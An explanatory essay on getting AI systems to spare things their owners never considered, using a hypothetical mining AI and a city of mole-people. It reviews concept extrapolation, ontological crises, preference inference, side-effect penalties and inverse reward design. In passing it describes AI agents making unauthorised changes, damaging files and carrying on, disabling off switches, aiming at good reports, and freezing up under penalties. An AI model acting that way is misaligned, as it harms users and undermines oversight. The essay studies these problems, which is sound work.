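Wentworth finds that having the farmer judge the AI's actions instead of its reports solves the problem only if the farmer can foresee what the actions will do. The plan "Open the sluice fully from May to September" doesn't mention that a well will run dry, and the farmer may be wrong about where the river goes. Or the farmer may have no concept of the action at all, as a premodern thinker would have had none of genetic engineering.

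Armstrong is more hopeful. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, he imagines an AI trained on videos of happy people. The goal that best fits the training is to make more such videos, but making actual humans happy also fits. He thinks an AI with a decent model of the world would find this second goal far more easily than one about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If designers can rule out the first goal, the second should be the next candidate. Armstrong strongly believes this but says he hasn't proved it.

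If he is right, the villagers' prospects are fairly good. The farmer and the AI both have a concept of a human being, and the villagers are as clear an example as anyone. The designers have to stop the AI from aiming at good reports, which is difficult, but they don't have to settle who the villagers are. The mole-people's prospects may be worse.

### Carrying a concern over to new cases

One step in Armstrong's procedure could help people the owner has never heard of. Before extending partial preferences to new situations, the procedure groups similar ones together. A fear of being mugged in an alley, for example, might become an aversion to violence and theft anywhere. In the same way, the owner's wishes about particular people, such as getting trapped miners out alive or not running over a cyclist, might become an aversion to killing people anywhere. The AI then has to decide what counts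 as a person.

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short paper co-written by Armstrong, explains why that can be hard. It argues that, outside mathematics, a concept is a bundle of features that usually go together. A stopped heart used to go with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain, so doctors could define death by the heart alone. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient up and about the next day. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. The paper uses "model splintering" for cases like this, where the features no longer occur together. Its remedy, concept extrapolation, is to extend the concept to the new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. In this case people redefined death as brain death, and they will have to change the definition again if medicine ever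 learns to rebuild brains.

An AI may have the wrong concept for years without making a mistake. Franklin and colleagues mention a system that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but was detecting chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* describes a rule that picks out dogs well enough in one setting, but in another accepts black rocks and rejects white poodles. An AI that learned about people from its owner's files might have learned to identify them by a postal address and a bank account. It would classify nearly everyone on the surface correctly, but it would classify the mole-people as rock because they have neither.

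Even a good concept may extend in more than one way. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong notes that temperature has split into two concepts, one in physics and one in the science of how warm things feel. His favourite example of a successful extension is from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the people who wrote the phrase didn't intend. But women were indisputably human, and Armstrong thinks human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line around humanity is clear. He expects they would have been harder to extend if Neanderthals were still around in large numbers. He suggests drawing the boundary wide for borderline cases, or not allowing such cases to exist. In the mine, the second option would mean killing the mole-people to keep the boundary clear.

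Where several versions of a value remain, Armstrong suggests a cautious mixture, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. Let *H* be the welfare of humans on the surface, which is 1,000 with the detour and 1,001 with the extra metal, and let *M* be the welfare of the mole-people. If one version of the owner's value counts only *H* and the other counts *H* + *M*, the AI maximises log *H* + log(*H* + *M*), which is equivalent to maximising *H* × (*H* + *M*). The straight route, where *M* is 0, scores 1,001 × 1,001, or 1,002,001. The detour scores 1,000 × (1,000 + *M*), so the AI takes it only if *M* is above 2.001. In this case the mixture is almost the same as adding the two versions directly, which gives a threshold of 2.

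Suppose the second version counts *M* alone. Destroying the city then sends log *M* to minus infinity, and no amount of metal could justify it. The mixture therefore gives the mole-people either almost no extra protection or an absolute veto, depending on the form of the second version. Armstrong calls the mixture "more a placeholder than a full method" and says it doesn't really work for values that are directly opposed.

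De Blanc (2011) takes a more formal approach in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces its model of the world and its goal makes no sense in the new one. For instance, an agent with a goal about the movement of atoms might adopt a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms. De Blanc builds a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. If the old utility function is *U*, the agent values a new state *s* at *U*(φ(*s*)), the utility of the old state it maps to. When the match is uncertain, φ assigns probabilities to the old states.

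The map should let each model simulate the other as closely as possible, and both should predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, then discovers it has five. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Ten searches from random starting points produced a sensible map. The two ends match the old ends, the places next to them match the old inner places, and the new middle place is split about evenly between the two old inner places. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

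The method worked in the corridor because the agent could see what it cared about, but it could fail badly in the mine. The owner's old model has rock and ore under the hill, and the new model also has a city. Suppose two states in the new model have the same amount of metal extracted, but the city is standing in one and gone in the other. If the owner's instruments measure only metal, both states give the same readings and lead to the same deliveries. A map chosen to match readings and predictions can then send both to a single old state, "mine dug", and the old utility function will value them equally, whether or not the mole-people's city survives.

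De Blanc presents the method as a way to open the subject and concedes that it is ad hoc, applies only to certain models, and takes too much computation for large ones. A reviewer of Wentworth's post saw the same problem in both works, although de Blanc deals with a single agent changing its model and Wentworth with translation from a person to an AI. The reviewer's own suggestion suits the mole-people better. Because people learn, the reviewer argues, their utility function has to make sense under every hypothesis they might come to believe, and each hypothesis needs its own translation back into their basic concepts. "People live under the hill" is a hypothesis the owner can already understand, and the wish that nobody should die applies to it directly, provided that "people" is the right word for the mole-people.

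### Humans, aliens, grubs and crystals

Suppose first that the mole-people are human, descended from miners who went underground three centuries ago and stayed. They have every feature the owner associates with people, except that they live without daylight. An AI could still find a rule that fits all the owner's past behaviour and leaves them out, such as "people matter unless they live more than 200 metres down". Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, put a similar puzzle to Armstrong, in which a person might want a high bank balance only until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one afterwards. Armstrong's answer is to ignore such reversals unless there is some evidence for them, though he admits that it takes human judgement to tell which changes are relevant. Depth is plainly not relevant, so the human mole-people are in the same position as the villagers, and the objection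 holds for them.

The mole-people could instead be intelligent but alien. They have language, houses and opinions, but they are unrelated to anything on the surface, have no faces, and share their memories. They have minds but no human ancestry, and the owner's concern could follow either. Some of the owner's wishes apply to such beings more clearly than others. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, Armstrong makes this point about a race of willing slaves, where our ideas about slavery may break down but we remain sure that we don't want to be slaves ourselves. A right to privacy may mean little to beings with shared memories, while the wish not to kill anyone who wants to live still applies fairly well. That wish would apply less well to conscious beings that feel neither pleasure nor displeasure. David Chalmers calls them Vulcans, and philosophers disagree about whether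 they have moral standing.

An AI may spare the aliens even if it doubts that the owner's concern covers them. Suppose the owner would give up one unit of metal to save a human life, and the AI thinks there is a probability *p* that this concern extends to the aliens. With 10,000 aliens in the city, the expected value of sparing it is 10,000 × *p* units, which exceeds the 0.1 units lost by the detour whenever *p* is above one in 100,000. An AI that averages over the possible meanings of the owner's concern will therefore go round the city even if it thinks the concern is very unlikely to include the aliens, whereas an AI that acts only on the most likely meaning will dig through the city even when *p* is 0.49.

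Averaging works much less well for the barely sentient. Replace the aliens with ten billion grubs living throughout the seam. Suppose the AI gives them one chance in a thousand of feeling anything, and counts a grub that does feel as a thousandth of a human. Their expected weight is 10,000 units of metal, a hundred times what the mine would produce, so the AI abandons the mine. It would abandon most other mines and farms for the same reason. If both guesses were one in a million, the grubs would weigh 0.01 units and the AI would dig. The AI can't use the owner's wish about people to choose between these guesses.

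Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to discussions of AI alignment, raised this difficulty against Armstrong's plan. Dai values positive conscious experiences but can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. Dai considered this a very hard philosophical problem and doubted that standard machine learning could solve it by generalising from examples. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet solve it, but replied that it belongs to a different part of the plan, which connects the symbols in people's heads to things in the world. Dai proposed studying what people are doing when they do philosophy, so that an AI might learn to do it too. An AI with a general concern for anything that can suffer would therefore still need a way to recognise whether the grubs can.

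The last case is a cave with no inhabitants, only enormous crystals that nobody has ever seen. Concern for people doesn't cover it, but the owner may have other general concerns that do. Someone who wants beautiful places to exist, seen or unseen, already values the cave the way Wentworth's traveller in spirit values a name on a distant plaque. Someone who only enjoys visiting beautiful places has no reason to want this one kept unless they could visit it. An owner who doesn't care about such places has no preference that could protect the cave. Whether it matters anyway depends on whether something can have value when nobody values it.

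The objection therefore holds for unconsidered goods that clearly fit a description the owner already cares about. It holds for the aliens if the owner cares about anything with a mind, or if the AI takes that possibility seriously and sparing them requires little sacrifice. It can't settle what to do about the grubs, and it holds for the cave only with some owners.

Even human mole-people are protected only if the owner cares about people in general. An owner who cares only about a few particular relatives and friends has no general concern that could cover them. For that owner, the case for digging is unchanged, and it applies to the villagers too.

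## The vase in the robot's path: reading wishes from the world, and penalising side effects

Alice asks her household robot to go to a purple door. The shortest route goes through a vase. She would mind losing the vase but forgot to say so.

The vase is an easier case than the mole-people, because a human preference about it exists and the robot only has to find it. The robot could also avoid breaking things regardless of what anyone prefers. Researchers developed both approaches mainly between 2018 and 2021. Neither requires Alice to list what the robot should spare, so either might help with things she has never thought about.

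### An unbroken vase as evidence

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that people live in their homes for a long time, and arrange them to suit themselves, before a robot arrives. If Alice didn't care about the vase in her home, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

This evidence can be strong. Suppose, for illustration, that people who don't care about the vase break it on four trips in ten, and people who do care never break it. If Alice doesn't care, the probability that the vase survives ten trips is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A robot that started with even odds and finds the vase intact after ten trips should therefore be 99.4% confident that she cares. After one trip, it should be only 62.5% confident.

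The robot usually can't learn anything from a carpet, because the carpet looks the same whether or not people walk on it. But if the carpet is pristine, people have probably been keeping off it, and the robot should too. This example comes from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which treats the state of a room as a choice its occupants made.

Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, an algorithm by Shah and colleagues, applies this reasoning to a whole room. It describes each state *s* by a list of features *f*(*s*), such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of them, *θ* · *f*(*s*). It also assumes that she chooses almost at random between options that are about equally good, and nearly always picks the best option when it is much better than the others. Under these assumptions, the weights *θ* determine the probability of every history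 she could have had in the room. The probabilities of all the histories that end in the observed state *s*₀ add up to *p*(*s*₀ | *θ*), and the algorithm looks for the weights that maximise this sum. The robot then maximises the inferred reward plus a multiple of the reward for its task.

Shah and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds against three other robots. The first only followed its instructions, the second was penalised for any change in the features, and the third had a penalty based on relative reachability, a measure explained below.

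| Test | Instructions only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on Alice's route | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Batteries, easy | Passes | Partly | Partly | Passes |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Vase off Alice's route | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

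The toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalised for any change broke it at once, because a broken train stays in the same place. In the apple test, the robot had no instructions. It saw two apples in a basket, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked some more. Shah and colleagues aren't sure this is desirable, since a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice set.

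The robot also has to guess how long Alice has been living there. It learns little if its guess is too short. If the guess is too long, it still learns what not to break but concludes that she can't care much about apples, since she would have had time to pick far more than two.

These tests used hand-written features and gave the robot complete knowledge of how its world worked. Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced both with learned models in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021). Their algorithm could reproduce a simulated robot's skill after seeing a single state from a skilled performance.

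People also leave things in the wrong place. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) points out that earlier methods for tidying robots typically assume that everything already in the room is in its proper place, which often isn't true. If Alice left her keys in the fridge by accident, a robot that took every detail as a choice might conclude that she likes to keep them there.

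### The vase off Alice's route

In the last test, the vase is on the robot's route but nowhere near Alice's shortest route to her own goal. The robot knows where Alice started, so it can tell that no sensible trip of hers would have broken the vase. Because the vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, its survival doesn't change the robot's estimate of whether she did. The algorithm gave broken vases a weight of nearly zero, and the robot walked through the vase.

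The mole-people are in the same position. Nobody on the surface has ever dug that deep, so their city would still be standing whether the owner treasured it, hated it or had never heard of it. Similarly, Shah and colleagues note that people want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but their algorithm would not infer this wish because the oxygen is there in spite of human action.

Oddly, the robot spares the vase if it doesn't know where Alice started. It has to consider that she may have started at the purple door, in which case her shortest route would have gone through the vase. Since the vase is intact, she may have gone round it on purpose. The vase survives because the robot considers this trip, which Alice never made. A mining AI that didn't know whether anyone had dug there before might similarly infer that earlier miners had left the city alone deliberately. The city would lose this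 protection once the AI read the owner's records and found that there had been no earlier miners.

The city does contain plenty of evidence about the mole-people's preferences, because they laid out the streets and keep the roofs up. An AI that put them in Alice's place and ran the same inference would learn that they want their city to stand. But the case for digging assumes that only the owner's preferences count, so learning this would not change what the AI does.

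### Penalising what the robot makes impossible

The second remedy doesn't depend on what Alice wants. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the robot a reward of

*r* − *β* × *d*

at each step, where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the world has moved from some baseline state, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

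One simple choice of *d* is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But once the robot has broken one vase, it can never get back, so it already pays the maximum penalty and has no reason to spare the next hundred. Relative reachability avoids this by considering every state the robot might want to reach. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*. In a world without chance, this is *γ* to the power of the number of steps needed, where *γ* is 1 or slightly less, and it is zero if the robot can't get there at all. If *s*ₜ is the current state and *s*′ₜ is the baseline, then

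*d* = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′ₜ; *s*) − *R*(*s*ₜ; *s*), 0)

where the sum runs over all |*S*| possible states *s*. In other words, *d* is the average loss of reachability. Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach, and breaking a second vase puts more states out of reach.

The penalty shouldn't stop a robot from doing its job. Krakovna and colleagues compare the vase with the eggs in an omelette. Going round the vase takes only a little longer, but the robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. With a moderate *β*, the penalty therefore outweighs the benefit of walking through the vase but not the benefit of making the omelette.

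### Choosing a baseline

The most obvious baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so the robot took the dish off the belt to keep the starting state within reach. On a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, relative reachability with this baseline scored 0, while a robot with no penalty scored 0.8.

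The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the robot had never done anything. A robot penalised for deviating from this baseline leaves the customer's sushi alone, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But the baseline fails when a belt is carrying a vase towards its destruction and the robot earns a reward for taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The robot therefore collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. It scored 0 when *γ* was below 1, compared with 0.98 with no penalty.

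The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so it penalises the robot for each change only once. To catch delayed effects, such as those of putting a vase on the belt, the method also compares what would happen after each option if the robot then stayed idle. With this baseline, relative reachability did well on both belts. It was also nearly optimal in a third test, in which the robot had to push a box out of its way without trapping the box in a corner.

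Sometimes doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving a car along a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so it is not penalised for spilling coffee over the seats. Or suppose an earlier contractor left an automatic drill running towards the mole-people's city. An AI with the stepwise baseline is not penalised for letting the drill carry on. The starting-state baseline would give it a reason to stop the drill, but this is the same reason that made the other robot take the customer's sushi.

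### Protecting goals instead of states

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which measures changes in how well the agent could achieve various goals. The designers give it a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward it could collect for goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then did its best, with later rewards counting for less. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, then

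Penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Scale = Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

and the agent maximises its task reward minus *λ* × Penalty / Scale. This uses the stepwise baseline, because it compares every action with doing nothing at the same moment.

The idea is that breaking things interferes with many goals at once, probably including the one the designers should have specified, so the auxiliary goals can be random. The penalty covers gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve these goals. An agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to achieve almost everything, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

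Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds. The agent had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to somebody. Their agent passed all five. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline passed three, and an agent with no penalty passed two. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five if it used the stepwise baseline and also penalised gains.

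With *λ* above 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty was then as large as the scale, which made the reward for finishing 1 − *λ*, a negative number.

These worlds had only dozens of states, while the games in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) have billions. They are based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents to build or remove patterns in these games, and measured how much the agents disturbed green cells that didn't affect the task reward. The method used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from images the agent collected while wandering at random.

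| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Encouragingly, the agent sometimes earned more reward with the penalty than without it, but when Turner and colleagues made the penalty strong enough, the agent stopped moving altogether.

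### What the penalties do for the mole-people

Relative reachability penalises the AI for destroying the city, provided that the AI's description of the world includes it. Once the city is gone, the AI can't reach any state in which it stands, so the penalty applies even if the owner has never heard of the mole-people. This remedy therefore succeeds where inferring wishes from the state of the world failed, but it gives every state equal weight.

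Suppose the world consists of the city and some blocks of rock, all of which the AI can destroy but never restore, and that *γ* is 1. With everything intact, the AI can reach every combination of surviving things. Destroying any one of them, whether a block or the city, halves the number of combinations it can still reach. A detour that removes *k* blocks therefore has a penalty of 1 − 1/2ᵏ. If the straight route removes *k* blocks and the city, its penalty is 1 − 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. As before, the straight route yields 100 units of metal and the detour yields 99.9.

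| Blocks removed | *β* above which the AI prefers the detour | *β* above which it doesn't mine at all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 114.2 |
| 8 | 51.2 | 100.3 |
| 10 | 204.8 | 100.0 |

Almost any reasonable *β* works with three blocks, but with ten, no value makes the AI take the detour. It digs through the city if the penalty is weak and doesn't dig at all if the penalty is strong. The city therefore survives only if the owner gives up all 100 units of metal, although the detour would have used up only 0.1. This happens because after ten blocks the AI has already lost 99.9% of the states it could once reach, so destroying the city adds hardly anything to the penalty.

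A detour is also likely to be longer. If it removes one more block than the straight route, the two plans have the same penalty, and the AI digs through the city for the extra metal. If it removes two more, destroying the city has the lower penalty.

A more detailed description of the world wouldn't solve this. It might record each of the 10,000 mole-people separately, but it would also record millions of pieces of rock, and either plan would then put nearly every state out of reach. The measure also ignores harm that the AI could undo. With *γ* at 1, the AI could lock the mole-people in a side tunnel for a year without any penalty for their captivity, as long as it could still let them out.

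With attainable utility preservation, the result depends on the auxiliary goals. If they are to keep the drills working, keep the shaft dry and build a road on the surface, destroying the city has no penalty, because none of them depends on the mole-people. Suppose there is also a fourth goal, to buy mushrooms from the mole-people, and each goal is worth 25 if the AI does nothing. Destroying the city then reduces the fourth from 25 to zero, for a penalty of 0.25 × *λ*. If the detour has no penalty, the AI takes it when *λ* is above 0.4. But anyone who thought of including the mushroom goal would already know about the mole-people.

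Random goals avoid this difficulty if they cover the whole state of the world, because some of them will happen to favour states in which the city stands. In larger worlds, the goals have to come from what the agent observes. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have distant effects that don't change its own prospects of achieving its goals.

A more basic limitation, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, is that this method protects only the agent's own options. The mole-people could lose everything while the AI could still do all that it could before. Turner and colleagues mention another method, empathic deep Q-learning, which preserves what a different agent in the environment can achieve. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) similarly combines a penalty for side effects with a model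 of other agents' minds. A penalty based on the mole-people's own prospects would reflect their loss. But the designers would have to decide which inhabitants of the seam count as agents, the same difficulty that the grubs raised for a general concern about anything that can suffer.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts attainable utility preservation to agents that can't see the whole world. He also ranks low impact above the task, so that an agent can't make up for a large impact by doing the task well. The penalty compares what the agent believes before and after it acts. The mining AI has surveyed the ground and knows about the city, but an AI that had missed the city could destroy it without penalty. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes this as a general obstacle, since impact measures need observable states and nobody can fully observe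 an open-ended environment.

### Why weeds and diseases benefit too

A penalty that protects the city regardless of what anyone wants will protect everything else in the same way. If a gardening robot pulled up the last specimen of an invasive weed on an island, it would put every state containing the weed out of reach, and so be penalised as if it had destroyed a rare orchid. Curing the last case of a disease would be penalised for the same reason. If the designers ask for the weed or the disease to be removed, the reward for the task can outweigh the penalty, as with the eggs. But if they forget to ask, the penalty discourages an improvement as much as it would discourage a harm.

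The batteries test shows this on a small scale. Alice wants her toy train to keep running, so the robot has to put in a battery from a supply that is never replaced. In the hard version, the robot's instructions mentioned only the purple door. Both penalties counted using a battery as a side effect, so the robot let the train stop. In the easy version, the instructions also mentioned the train, but the robot still kept it running only if the penalty was weak. The robot that inferred Alice's wishes succeeded in both versions. It inferred from the missing battery and the running train that she was happy to use up batteries to keep the train going.

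Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving the states different weights, which the robot could learn from human feedback. This would let the gardener's robot remove the weed. But the weights would then come from the preferences of people who have never heard of the mole-people. Those preferences might still protect the city if they include a general concern for people, as the owner's might, but then the protection comes from that concern and not from the penalty. If the weights are equal, the city gets no more protection than the weed.

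### Side effects of language-model agents

Today's AI agents are mostly language models that use tools such as email and file systems. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) links these agents' side effects to the earlier work on relative reachability, but notes that researchers have mostly studied such effects when evaluating models, not when training them.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer versions have since replaced. Each model attempted 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The researchers specified which changes the user had authorised and counted any other change as damage, apart from minor bookkeeping. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. When the request was ambiguous, the rate was 38.8%,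 even though the models were told to ask for clarification. In a smaller test with three models, a rule requiring confirmation cut the damage by 52–71% but reduced task success by 13–17 percentage points.

This method replaces the baseline with a list of permissions. Under the case for digging, the AI may do anything that the owner's preferences don't oppose, but here it may do only what somebody has authorised. The city would be off limits unless somebody mentioned it. Such lists are practical for email, where every change is a separate record, but a mine disturbs far more things than anyone could list. A broad permission to "remove the rock along this route" might also let the AI into the city.

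Real agents also cause damage beyond the work they were given. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines reports of agents damaging people's files. In 42% of the reports, the damage reached outside the project. Among the reports that recorded how the agent reacted, 68% said it carried on as if nothing had happened. All of these reports describe damage, so they don't show how often agents cause it.

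An experiment in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) comes closer to the mole-people, because the victims weren't there to object. Language-model agents could do each other favours, some of which harmed an absent team. A penalty for this harm reduced the share of harmful favours from 43.9% to 24.1% in the situations designed to test it. It also reduced the rate of favours from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. So some of the improvement came from helping less. The researchers could penalise this harm only because they knew about the absent team.

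Penalties can make language-model agents too cautious as well. *RLVP* (2026) describes an "inaction trap", in which an agent trained on penalties alone learns to avoid them by doing nothing useful, and its success rate fell to zero in every training run. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) instead adjusts the strength of an attainable-utility-style penalty as the agent works, according to how often the agent causes harm, though somebody still has to recognise the harm when it happens.

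### Avoiding situations where moral concepts break down

Armstrong's rule in *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* penalises cases such as a race of willing slaves, but it would let the gardener's robot pull up weeds, since nobody's moral concepts depend on weeds.

Armstrong accepts that the rule partly overrides people's preferences, because they may not share its caution. But he expects people's reflection to outweigh the rule in some cases. For example, the traditional associations around sexuality no longer hold, and people may be happy with that after thinking about it. He admits that the rule is somewhat biased towards the status quo, but considers this prudent while an AI is still working out somebody's values, and thinks any recklessness can wait until the AI acts on them.

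One commenter questioned this bias by reversing the examples. The commenter described a world where everyone is happier than we are and their desires never conflict, but nobody can conceive of liberty, then asked whether we should change these people to be more like us and, if not, why we should refuse to become more like them. The commenter eventually agreed that such cases are ambiguous and that some bias is justified, but worried that the rule might permit only changes that make nobody worse off. Armstrong replied that the rule preserves people's current values, which can still favour changes that benefit some people and leave others worse off.

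Another commenter asked about a wizard who brainwashes someone into becoming a willing slave. Most people would want to undo the spell, even though the victim now prefers to serve. One reply was that undoing the spell would partly satisfy the victim's earlier preferences about their own future, whereas a race created to serve never had any other preferences. The commenter wanted to know why people's preferences about their descendants and other sentient beings should count for less than preferences about their own future.

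Armstrong says he aims to capture the values of a specific human at a specific time. If that human is the mine's owner today, the rule preserves the values of somebody who has never heard of the mole-people.

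## Lava the designers never thought of: treating silence as uncertainty and asking first

An engineer wants a robot to fetch a pot of gold. She expects the ground to be grass or dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the gold quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot does well in her tests. When she deploys it, the shortest route to the gold crosses lava. Her reward function contains no penalty for lava, so the robot drives into it.

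*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to argue that a robot should treat the missing penalty for lava as uncertainty about what its designers want, rather than take its reward function literally. The robot should then either avoid the lava or ask about it. The mining AI could do the same with the city. Unlike the penalties for side effects, this approach bases the decision on the owner's preferences.

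### What a stated reward is evidence about

The key assumption is that the engineer chose her reward function because it would make the robot behave well in the situations she had in mind. The function therefore provides evidence about what she wants in those situations, but little about what she wants in others.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with ordinary conversation. If somebody says that some of the apples are red, listeners conclude that not all are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. But that conclusion depends on the speaker having considered saying "all". The engineer never considered lava, so the robot can't conclude from her silence that she doesn't mind it.

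Write *v* for the weights in the reward function she wrote, and *θ* for the weights she meant. Let *φ*(*v*) be the average features of the routes that a robot following *v* takes in her test environment, such as the number of steps on grass. The probability of her writing *v* is then

*P*(*v* | *θ*) ∝ exp(*β* × *θ* · *φ*(*v*))

where *β* measures how good she is at writing reward functions. The robot knows *v* and wants *θ*, so it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying this probability by how plausible each *θ* was to begin with.

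Suppose she could have written only two reward functions, one that sends the robot along the dirt and one that sends it over the grass. She wrote the one for dirt. The robot assigns equal prior probability to three possibilities, and *β* is 1.

| What she wants | Value to her of the dirt route | Value to her of the grass route | Chance of writing the dirt reward | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
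| Avoid grass, lava doesn't matter | 2 | 0 | 88% | 47% |
| Avoid grass and lava | 2 | 0 | 88% | 47% |
| Seek grass, lava doesn't matter | 0 | 2 | 12% | 6% |

The robot has learned a lot about grass and nothing about lava. The top two rows would stay level no matter how long she tested it on grass and dirt. If it had started out thinking she probably hated lava, it would still think so.

A real calculation has to consider every reward function she might have written and work out how the robot would behave under each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two shortcuts. The robot can sample a limited number of reward functions, or it can treat *v* as if the engineer had demonstrated the behaviour *v* produces *β* times and infer her wishes from those demonstrations.

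Similarly, the mine's owner had solid rock in mind when asking for metal, so the instruction leaves the AI just as unsure about *w*, the weight on the city, as before.

### Planning for the worst case

Being unsure doesn't save the city by itself. If the AI thinks *w* is equally likely to be −50, 0 or 50, the average is 0, and an AI that maximises expected reward will dig just as if it were certain of 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make their robot cautious. It samples several sets of weights from its beliefs, scores each route by the weights that make that route look worst, and takes the route with the best of these scores:

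best route = argmax over routes of (min over sampled *θ* of *θ* · *φ*(route))

This rule needs a reference point. If the AI measures from the present, when the city is standing, digging through it gains 100 units of metal and loses *w*, for a worst case of 50. The detour gains 99.9 whatever *w* is, so the AI takes it. If the AI instead measures from a world with no city, the straight route scores 100 whatever *w* is, while the detour scores 99.9 + *w*, which could be as low as 49.9, so the AI digs. With expected reward, the reference point wouldn't matter, because moving it changes every route's expected score by the same amount.

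Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points for the robot, which were its starting state, the average features in the test environment, and a comparison with all the other available routes. The test environment average worked best, which they attributed to that environment's similarity to the world where they then used the robot. It might be a bad reference point for the mine, because the owner's idea of a mine has no city in it. If the AI describes each plan by what is left standing afterwards, removing the city brings the world closer to the reference point. If it describes each plan by what the drill goes through, as the lava robot describes routes by what they cross, the detour around the city is closer.

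They also found it safer to pick the worst weights separately for each step than once for the whole route. With only a few samples, it is easier to find a set with a low weight for lava than one with low weights for every kind of ground at once.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a related rule. It trains an AI against a set of plausible rewards, those that correlate well enough with the true one. If no city appears in the training data, rewards that differ only in how they value cities will all qualify. But an AI trained on such data also gets no practice in avoiding cities.

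### What happened in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their robot in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and about 5% of the ground on the test maps was lava. They compared their robot with one that took its reward function literally and counted how often each ended up on lava.

In the easiest version, the robot's description of each square indicated whether it was lava, but the reward function didn't penalise lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided it. Another version had two sensors that always agreed during training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The literal robot could head for these squares, while the cautious robot preferred a target on which both sensors agreed.

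The harder versions are more like the mine, because the robot had no indicator for lava. It received 50 numbers for each square, and their typical values depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give the target +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2, and fitted a reward function to 1,000 sample readings from those three terrains. The cautious robot still avoided lava, because the readings there were unlike any in the sample and weights that penalised them were as plausible as the designer's.

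Then the researchers added a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target before the robot evaluated it. Every method did much worse. The classifier had no label for lava, so it had to use one of the other three, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava square a target. So an AI that works from raw survey readings may not need the concept of a city to be wary of one, but if it first sorts the ground into ore, rock and water, it may lose the only sign that something is different.

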